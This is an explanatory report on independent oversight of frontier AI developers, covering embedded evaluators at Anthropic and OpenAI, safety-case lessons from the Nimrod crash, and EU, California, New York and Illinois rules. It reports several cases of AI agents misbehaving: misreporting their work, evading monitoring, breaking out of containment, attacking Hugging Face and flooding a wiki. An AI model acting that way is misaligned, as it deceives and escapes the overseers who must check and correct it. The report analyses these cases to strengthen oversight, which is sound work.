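On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that these evaluators would verify whether a company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would also adopt the idea, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

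The evaluators and the companies then disagreed over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies were seeking strict editorial control as late as October 5. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic announced its terms on October 15. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access:

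| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may require narrow redactions | None named |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This is an improvement on the METR and Redwood inquiry at OpenAI, where the company had much broader power to redact.

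OpenAI's arrangement, announced on November 16, is narrower. It signed agreements with four organizations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether the company's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
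- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

None of these assignments is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first duty on Amodei's list. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's Slack, and they must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI responded that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

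These limits matter particularly for detecting habituation. An evaluator with transcripts could have found the agents' message board in June, but would have needed the on-call staff's messages or a frank conversation with them to learn why they thought the evaluation could continue. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

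Employees may also be reluctant to talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed Balesni's account. Whoever is right, rotating evaluators will not make staff who fear for their jobs more willing to talk.

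### Different risks at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's arrangement is more exposed to the familiarity threat. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff may share information with the METR team much as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. This is the best way for evaluators to learn what the staff know, but people who share an office and a problem every day tend to start thinking alike. The published terms, as reported, do not limit how long an evaluator may stay.

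OpenAI's evaluators face nearly the opposite problem. Someone who stays for six weeks has little time to grow used to anything, but may leave before understanding the company well enough to notice what is missing. In the model above, each of these short stays would count as a first year. OpenAI could avoid much of this problem by renewing the agreements, and it already plans a second assessment with Transluce, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027.

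Financial dependence varies by evaluator. METR accepts no fees from developers, but Accenture does. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, through Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, much the same conclusion Congress reached about auditors after Enron.

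Even unpaid evaluators depend on the developer for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Gujarat's plants had the same power over their auditors, since a plant could hire a different auditor the year after an unfavorable reading.

| Reviewer | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Limit on tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
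| US company auditor | The company's independent directors | The company | Five years for the lead partner, none for the firm |
| Gujarat auditor, new system | Random assignment | A common pool | New assignment each year |
| NRC resident inspector | The NRC | The NRC, largely from industry fees | Seven years |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | None announced |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | None announced |

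Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could take over the choice of reviewer, since its power over outside reviews already resembles that of the independent directors who hire a company's auditor. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi pointed out that the trust had not asked for a review of Anthropic's August risk report when the company published it. Amodei (2026) wants the law to require embedded evaluators, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* includes them among five principles for legislation. Such a law would stop developers from ending the arrangement, but it would not stop them from choosing their own evaluators unless it gave that choice to someone else.

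### Whether METR has softened

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times since October 2025, which allows an early test of the familiarity threat. If METR were growing too trusting, its reviews should have become milder.

The record so far suggests the opposite. For its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts and agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. In March 2026, METR reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and judged the evidence "generally clearly represented" but asked for more analysis in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

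In May, METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report on October 20. On November 5, it reviewed the section on automated research and found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration.

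This is reassuring but weak evidence. The subject changed from sabotage to automated research, where METR may have found Anthropic's case poorer from the start. Automated research is the only section METR reviewed in two successive reports, and it was critical both times. The risks also grew. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic raised its own rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" that month. A reviewer whose standards had slipped could still sound harsher if the danger from the models had grown faster than the standards slipped. All five reviews also fall within 13 months, mostly before METR's staff moved into Anthropic's offices.

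A better test would copy the Chinese study. METR published two versions of its March and May reviews because Anthropic was revising its reports in the meantime. The changes Anthropic makes in response to a reviewer are the closest thing in AI to audit adjustments. If METR counted these changes and graded their importance in every review, a long decline with no improvement in the drafts would suggest that METR had begun to accept what it once questioned.

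### Rotation when there are few reviewers

A strict rule that evaluators must leave after a few years would be hard to carry out now, because few organizations can do the work. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If Anthropic had to replace it, the candidates would include the three other organizations at OpenAI, but each specializes in only part of METR's job. Reuters reported that the companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but shrink the pool further and stop evaluators from comparing what different developers treat as normal. An evaluator who had seen one company halt tests over a message board would be more likely to object if another company let such tests continue.

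Rotating people within METR would be cheaper than rotating METR itself, just as replacing an audit partner is cheaper than replacing the firm. If METR replaced two of its six embedded staff every eight months, each would stay for two years, and at least four of the six would always have eight months' experience or more. Newcomers could first grade old incidents without seeing the team's earlier grades, which would show whether the veterans' standards had changed. Rotating staff would not correct a bias shared by the whole organization, such as METR's worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in.

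Developers could borrow the practice of back-checking. A second organization could redo a random part of METR's work from the same records, with neither side knowing in advance which part. Apollo or Transluce could do this in weeks without having to learn how the whole company works, and METR could do the same for them. Developers could pay for the checks through a common fund, with someone else deciding who checks whom. A large disagreement between two evaluators would show readers which conclusions to distrust, but agreement would not prove the evaluators right, since they come from the same small field and often share its assumptions.

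## When safety review becomes paperwork: the Nimrod safety case

An independent reviewer can still approve an organization's work without reading it. This happened in Britain before the loss of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft. On September 2, 2006, it caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Charles Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the official review, attributed the fire to leaking fuel ignited by an exposed hot pipe.

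The aircraft had a safety case that should have identified this danger. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that gives an organized argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use such reports, and in September 2026 OpenAI said AI developers should work toward them too.

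### How the Nimrod safety case failed

BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, drew up the safety case with a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from 2001 to 2005 and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. In October 2009, the Haddon-Cave Review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

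The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The review found that this assumption had turned the safety case into a box-ticking exercise, as Bruxelles2 (2009) reported. The long record was real evidence, but much of it came from flights without midair refueling, and those flights could not show that refueling was safe. The RAF had added midair refueling in a hurry during the Falklands War of 1982, and the review thought that fuel overflowing during refueling had most likely fed the fire.

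BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", according to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. A hazard could have both labels, so between 40 and 70 percent had an unfinished assessment. One of them was Hazard H73, a fire around the hot pipe, which BAE Systems had recorded but left both open and unclassified.

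At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the task. The review found that the company had deliberately not disclosed how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ then expressed satisfaction without reading BAE Systems' reports. Independent advisers have less reason to ignore problems, but rotating them would have made little difference here unless the next one had read the reports.

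In November 2004, less than two years before the accident, a duct in the same hot-air system ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The review said this should have been a "wake up call". The safety case was still unfinished, so the team preparing it could have re-examined the fire hazard.

The review traced these failures partly to pressure for savings, a loss of technical skills, and managers for whom airworthiness had become a part-time duty. BAE Systems apologized and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures (*Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, 2009). The government agreed to create a military aviation authority (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009).

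### Why organizations produce reassuring paperwork

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, described one cause in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often can't inspect an organization's work directly, because there is too much of it or it is too specialized, so they check its system of checks instead. Power called this the "control of control". An auditor may confirm that a hospital has a procedure for reviewing errors without finding out whether the reviews are any good. The Nimrod project had a hazard log, an independent adviser and a formal acceptance meeting, so it could have passed such an audit while the fire hazard remained open.

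The American sociologist Lee Clarke studied organizations' plans for disasters they have little experience of handling. In *Mission Improbable* (1999) he called many of these plans "fantasy documents", because they reassure the public and the planners without being workable. Before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the oil industry had plans for cleaning up a very large spill there, although nobody had ever cleaned up a spill that large. The plans helped persuade people that the risk was under control, but they failed to contain the spill. AI developers face the same temptation to write reassuring but unworkable plans for containing models more capable than any they have tested.

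In a 2019 paper, Drew Rae and David Provan, who study safety in organizations, distinguish "safety work" from "the safety of work." Safety work is anything people do mainly for safety, such as audits, training and risk assessments. The safety of work is how well the organization prevents harm. Some safety work exists to demonstrate safety to regulators, customers or managers, and it can succeed at that without making the operation safer. The £400,000 safety case helped the Nimrod project demonstrate safety, but it did not lead anyone to insulate the hot pipe or remove the source of the fuel.

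### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

The auditor compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it advances 40 percent of men and 24 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law requires employers to publish this ratio but doesn't set a minimum, and an employer with a poor result may keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

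In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5 percent of the employers had posted an audit. The law requiring these audits covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool doesn't count, or is ignoring the law.

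In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Most job applicants can't tell that a tool has rejected them, so the low number of complaints was weak evidence of compliance.

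The Nimrod safety case and New York's hiring-bias audits both lacked a consequence for a bad or missing answer. BAE Systems could hand over the safety case with a hazard still open. An employer could keep using a hiring tool after publishing a ratio that suggested bias, and if it published nothing, probably no one would follow up.

### What routine paperwork preserves

Defenders of dull paperwork argue, with good reason, that staff leave and memories fade, but a written record lets later readers see what an organization once considered unacceptable. Vaughan could reconstruct the O-ring decisions only because NASA had written them down. The *Columbia* board could count 3,200 waivers because each one was on paper. In the US Navy's submarine program, a missing record is a reason to keep a submarine in port.

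The Nimrod case partly supports this argument. Because BAE Systems had labeled hazard H73 "Open", Haddon-Cave could show that work on it was unfinished. If engineers had only discussed the hazard in conversation, he might have concluded that nobody had thought of it. Wright and colleagues could count missing audits only because the law specified where employers had to post them.

However, in these examples people learned from the records after the harm, or from outside the organization. Records protect the next crew only if somebody must act on them in time. For the Nimrod, a rule that any open hazard of catastrophic severity blocks acceptance would have made the existing log useful without lengthening it. A manager could still have waived the rule, but only by signing a document that named the fire hazard. When paperwork has become a ritual, it is therefore often better to tie a decision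 to it than to abolish it.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for the safety of reinforcement learning. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning of OpenAI's most advanced models continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings behavior that is hard to foresee.

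The documentation would cover how training shapes a model's behavior, how well the test environment contains the model, and how staff monitor it. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's account on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team must write a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and assesses the risk independently. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

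Several of these measures address failures in the Nimrod case.

| Failure in the Nimrod case | OpenAI's guideline | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff assumed the aircraft was safe | Someone outside the team writes a dissent | The dissenter still works for OpenAI |
| The adviser signed off without reading the reports | Several leaders each have a veto, and auditors get enough access to check the claims | A leader can decline to use a veto without reading the case |
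| A ruptured duct did not reopen the analysis | A new problem that could invalidate the case triggers a plan to pause every affected run | Someone must recognize that the problem matters |
| The manufacturer hid how much was unfinished | Staff keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter | The records cover what agents did, not what staff left undone |

The vetoes are a real change from OpenAI's 2025 framework, which gave its Safety Advisory Group only an advisory role. They give the head of safety a power like that of the Navy's safety office, which can stop a submarine's certification. But the senior leader in charge of a training run also answers for its safety case, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews. That gives the leader reason both to take safety seriously and to describe the case as finished.

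Staff following the guidelines might repeat another Nimrod failure if they judge a model by its record in a different setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also notes that a safety case covers a system only in a given context. OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A model that behaved well in a sealed training environment could be as poorly understood on an employee's computer as the Nimrod was once it began refueling in flight. OpenAI partly closed this gap in November, when it said that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release.

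thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the guidelines a good list but doubts that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. The newsletter would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, and would count an attempt at misbehavior as an incident even if safeguards stopped it. Counting attempts would directly help against habituation, because staff who see a safeguard work many times may come to treat the attempts as harmless. The blocked attempts are near misses.

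David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in October 2026. In an essay quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that people need to look beyond specific rules and laws and talk about culture. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* similarly concluded from the Nimrod that safety cases are worthless unless safety is part of engineering and operations. This is true but hard to act on, because culture is hard to measure, and it is easier to test whether a particular review works.

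### Has the review ever stopped anything?

If a review never stops or delays anything, either all the work is safe or the review is missing unsafe work. Suppose one training run in ten has a serious flaw, and a good review catches 80 percent of such flaws. There is a 19 percent chance that it will stop none of the first 20 runs, but less than a 4 percent chance that it will stop none of the first 40. A short streak of approvals therefore doesn't prove that the review has become a formality, but a long one should worry people unless they have other evidence that flaws are rare.

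OpenAI's recent safety decisions do well on this test. In August it paused many uses of its models in research clusters and assessed each workload before letting it resume. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that a significant number of workloads were still paused, and that the new security standards had caused significant costs and delays. In September the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done.

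But those decisions don't show that safety cases work, because OpenAI made them before or at about the time it published the guidelines. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on October 1, three days after publication. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes tighter security and a ban on internet access before the restart, but doesn't mention a safety case. By November 18, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases. A better test would be a run that OpenAI stopped because of a dissent or a veto.

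### Can reviewers find a planted flaw?

An organization can test its reviewers by planting errors in a safety case and keeping a sealed list of them. Suppose it plants ten, and the reviewers find seven, along with 14 genuine errors. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers catch about 70 percent, so the case began with about 20 genuine errors and about six remain. Genuine errors are often subtler than planted ones, so the estimate of six is probably too low. But even a few crude planted errors would have exposed an adviser who had not opened the reports.

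OpenAI already tests its containment in a similar way, by having teams of AI agents try to break out. Before the October restart, they found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. METR and Redwood stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring and found a way agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but The Straits Times noted that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. These exercises test the safeguards, and OpenAI could also use planted errors to test the leaders who approve the safety case.

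### Did the authors write the conclusion first?

The name "safety case" encourages people to assume a system is safe and look for evidence to support that. Haddon-Cave preferred the term "risk case" in his review. As a simple check, the people preparing the case can write down, before any tests, which results would make them recommend stopping. Reviewers can then compare that page with the final version and see whether a bad result led them to change the limit instead of the recommendation.

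OpenAI's guidelines partly do this. They call for blocking thresholds on how often a model recognizes that it is being tested, since a model that knows may behave better than usual. If OpenAI also set and published such thresholds for its other tests, readers would know what results would have been too poor. They could not learn this from its documents on Astra.

The four claims that Apollo Research is examining at OpenAI are also specific enough to be disproved. According to thezvi, they are that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A single confirmed attempt during internal use would disprove the third claim, even if the rest of the evidence looked good.

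### Who reads it?

In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of AI safety cases and noted that a full one "could easily be hundreds of pages long". At three minutes a page, a senior leader would need 15 hours to read 300 pages, and might have to repeat this for every major run. Busy people will rely on a summary, and the team that wants approval may write it. At NASA, an 18-page analysis of O-ring damage had become one page by the time it reached headquarters.

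Haddon-Cave's review recommended shorter documents, written and used by the people who run the system. Risktec explains that its principles form the acronym SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. However, a short safety case can leave out the detail that would reveal a mistake. OpenAI could keep the full evidence for auditors and have the dissenting reviewer, rather than the training team, write the first page that leaders read. That page should list every unresolved hazard, which for the Nimrod would have included H73.

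## What laws and codes require of AI developers

OpenAI adopted its safety cases voluntarily and could drop them, whereas legal duties are harder to drop. Since 2025, the European Union and three American states have placed such duties on companies that develop the most capable models. These laws mostly let each developer set its own limits, but require it to disclose them and explain any change. Outsiders can therefore see more easily when a developer changes its limits, but they can't always prevent it.

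### Risk tiers under the EU code

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks, such as helping people make weapons or escaping human control. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission could begin enforcing them a year later. A code of practice explains how to comply. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the code is voluntary, so a company may comply in another way.

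A developer that signs the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must define measurable tiers for each major risk. At least one tier must be higher than any its model has reached, so the developer sets the next threshold before a model gets there. It must also describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. Anthropic had dropped a similar promise a few months before the code appeared.

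Before releasing a model, the developer must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and, unlike NASA's launch waivers, lists foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer must update the report.

A developer that changes its framework must record how and why, and give the AI Office the unredacted version within five business days of approving it. It must also reassess the whole framework every 12 months, or sooner if serious incidents or near misses suggest that a model's risks are unacceptable.

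One exemption could allow drift. A developer can skip outside evaluation if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and the developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk. Once the new model has passed the developer's own full assessment, it can serve as the reference for the next. Suppose each model scores 3 percent higher than the last, and the developer calls each increase minor. The tenth successor would score 34 percent higher than the original, and no outside evaluator would have tested any of the ten. The fixed tiers still apply to every model, but only the developer would be checking whether a model had reached one.

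OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to follow the code. The framework calls its tiers for loss of control "exploratory", except those for self-improvement. The lowest tier describes a model that deceives people in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios, and the next describes one that can reliably evade detection. An agent that deceives people unprompted but often gets caught fits neither description well. OpenAI's examples of reasons to update a model's report include serious incidents but not near misses, though the code lists both. These are only examples in a public summary, so OpenAI may still count near misses internally.

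### Outside evaluators in Europe

The code requires developers to have independent outside evaluators test a model, unless the model qualifies for the exemption or the developer searched early and found no suitable evaluator. An independent evaluator must not depend on the developer financially or operationally. Anthropic pays Faculty for its embedded evaluation, and Faculty might not count as independent if those fees made it dependent on Anthropic.

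After release, developers must also give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. These protections are stronger than several terms evaluators accepted at OpenAI in 2026. But those evaluators were studying training and internal use, where most of that year's warning signs appeared.

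The code doesn't limit how long the same evaluator may stay. A developer could use one organization for every model and still comply.

### Incident deadlines and the German wiki

Under the code, the deadline for an initial incident report depends on the harm. Developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. They have 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A final report, with a root cause analysis, is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

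If the Hugging Face attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had until July 25 to report it, five days after investigators connected its agents to the attack. OpenAI told the public on July 21, so the deadline would have made little difference.

The takeover of the German wiki is harder to classify. The Next Web points out that OpenAI had signed the code but that the episode fits neither of its categories for security breaches and serious harm. The agents filled a nearly abandoned site with posts, so nobody could easily show a serious breach or serious damage to property. Even if OpenAI had reported the episode to the AI Office, the public might not have found out, since the code doesn't require the office to publish reports.

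The AI Act has a separate reporting system for high-risk uses of AI, such as deciding who gets access to education. Those reports are due within two to 15 days, according to Latham & Watkins. The European Commission's draft guidance on these reports (2025) explains that the Act defines a "serious incident" but creates no duty to report mere "incidents". *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the AI system.

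Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes an AI system's risks stay fairly stable after release, whereas agents adapt as they work. They also think regulators who check only intermittently, with limited expertise and money, will struggle to intervene in time. Yearly assessments happen often enough to catch a slow change in a company's written thresholds, but they would not have caught the change in how OpenAI's agents behaved between May and July.

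### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies most of its duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

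The developer chooses the thresholds, and the law doesn't require them to be measurable. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore loosen a threshold, release a model under the new one, and explain the change up to a month later. Anthropic and OpenAI have usually given their reasons on the day of the change, which is sooner than the law requires.

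The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. This gives companies some reason to keep their published promises, but it also encourages them to write vague ones, because a breach of a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards is usually less clear than a breach of a precise limit. The maximum fine is also small, at 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company that barely meets the revenue test.

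Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
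- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under California's law, only deception of the developer can qualify as a reportable incident without causing harm, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack caused no known death or injury, nor damage on the scale of $1 billion. It might have qualified as deception, because it took place during a test of hacking skill, not one designed to provoke deception. But OpenAI would first have had to conclude that the agents' behavior materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. So on a plain reading, the law may not have required a report of the attack, the year's best-known AI incident.

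### Whom California protects for speaking up

SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel for these reports, update the employee who made a report every month, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. Such a channel might have helped the controllers in Washington whose superiors suppressed their warnings.

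This part of the law protects employees who report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors or certain colleagues with power to investigate, but not those who report to outside evaluators. It may therefore offer little help to the two former OpenAI employees who believe the company fired them for how they communicated with evaluators, although California protects whistleblowers in other ways. Reporting also depends on an employee being alarmed, and someone who has grown used to an anomaly will see nothing to report.

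### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act follows California's model but will give developers less time, 72 hours, to report an incident. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* explains that the clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The deadline therefore doesn't limit how long staff can take to decide that an event matters.

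The law creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services that will register developers, charge them fees and issue regulations. The office could use those regulations to define vague terms more precisely, which would leave developers less room to interpret them. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

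Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers' compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin a year later. Developers must also report critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

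Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the law otherwise closely tracks the definitions and structure of the California and New York laws. A compliance audit can establish whether a developer followed its framework, but it may not reveal that the framework has become easier to follow unless the auditor compares it with earlier versions. Similarly, the Nimrod's safety adviser approved a process while the fire hazard was still unresolved. The official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) covers auditors' access and the publication of results. These provisions should at least make it harder to sign off without evidence.

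### California's bills on auditors

Two California bills deal with who may assess or audit AI. According to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organizations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence, transparency and accountability. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote on September 9 that both bills had passed the legislature and were on their way to Governor Gavin Newsom. OpenAI supported both bills.

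Common standards could enlarge the small pool of reviewers, which would make rotation more practical. But Lehane doesn't mention any rule on who chooses or pays the auditor. A license alone would not remove the pressure to please a client, which distorted auditors' readings in Gujarat.

### The White House accord and Congress

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House, the Associated Press reported. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The committee could hear about a waiver that managers would rather keep to themselves, as NASA's booster managers did with the launch constraint. But courts cannot enforce the accord, and a company would not break the law by weakening its controls.

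Lehane had called earlier that month for mandatory national rules. OpenAI wants developers to notify an organization promptly when a model, during development or testing, gets around the organization's security controls without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected data or systems. That would cover Hugging Face, but probably not the wiki or an agent that tried to break in and failed.

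Congress has not passed such rules. By late November, it had also not passed Senator Markey's bill for an investigation board or the rival House bill.

### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | Binding? | Takes effect | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | The Act is binding; the code is a voluntary way to comply | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | European Commission |
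| California SB 53 | Yes | January 2026 | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | January 2027 | New state office and attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | State authorities; incident reports go to the attorney general and emergency agency |
| California SB 813 | Not yet law on September 9, 2026 | Depends on signature | State of California |
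| California AB 1405 | Not yet law on September 9, 2026 | Depends on signature | State of California |
| White House accord | No | Signed September 2026 | Nobody, in court |

The next table compares the same instruments with the defenses. "None known" means no such rule appears in the instrument's text or in published descriptions of it.

| Instrument | Fixed criteria | Notice of changes | Near-miss reporting | Outside investigation | Reviewer rotation | Severity series |
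|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Measurable tiers, one not yet reached | To the AI Office within 5 business days | Only when linked to a serious incident | Commission can demand information and access | None | None |
| SB 53 | Developer's own thresholds | Public, within 30 days | Only serious deception of the developer | Attorney general can sue | None | Yearly totals from 2027, without a severity scale |
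| RAISE Act | Developer's own safety plan | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | State can enforce the law | None known | Yearly state publication |
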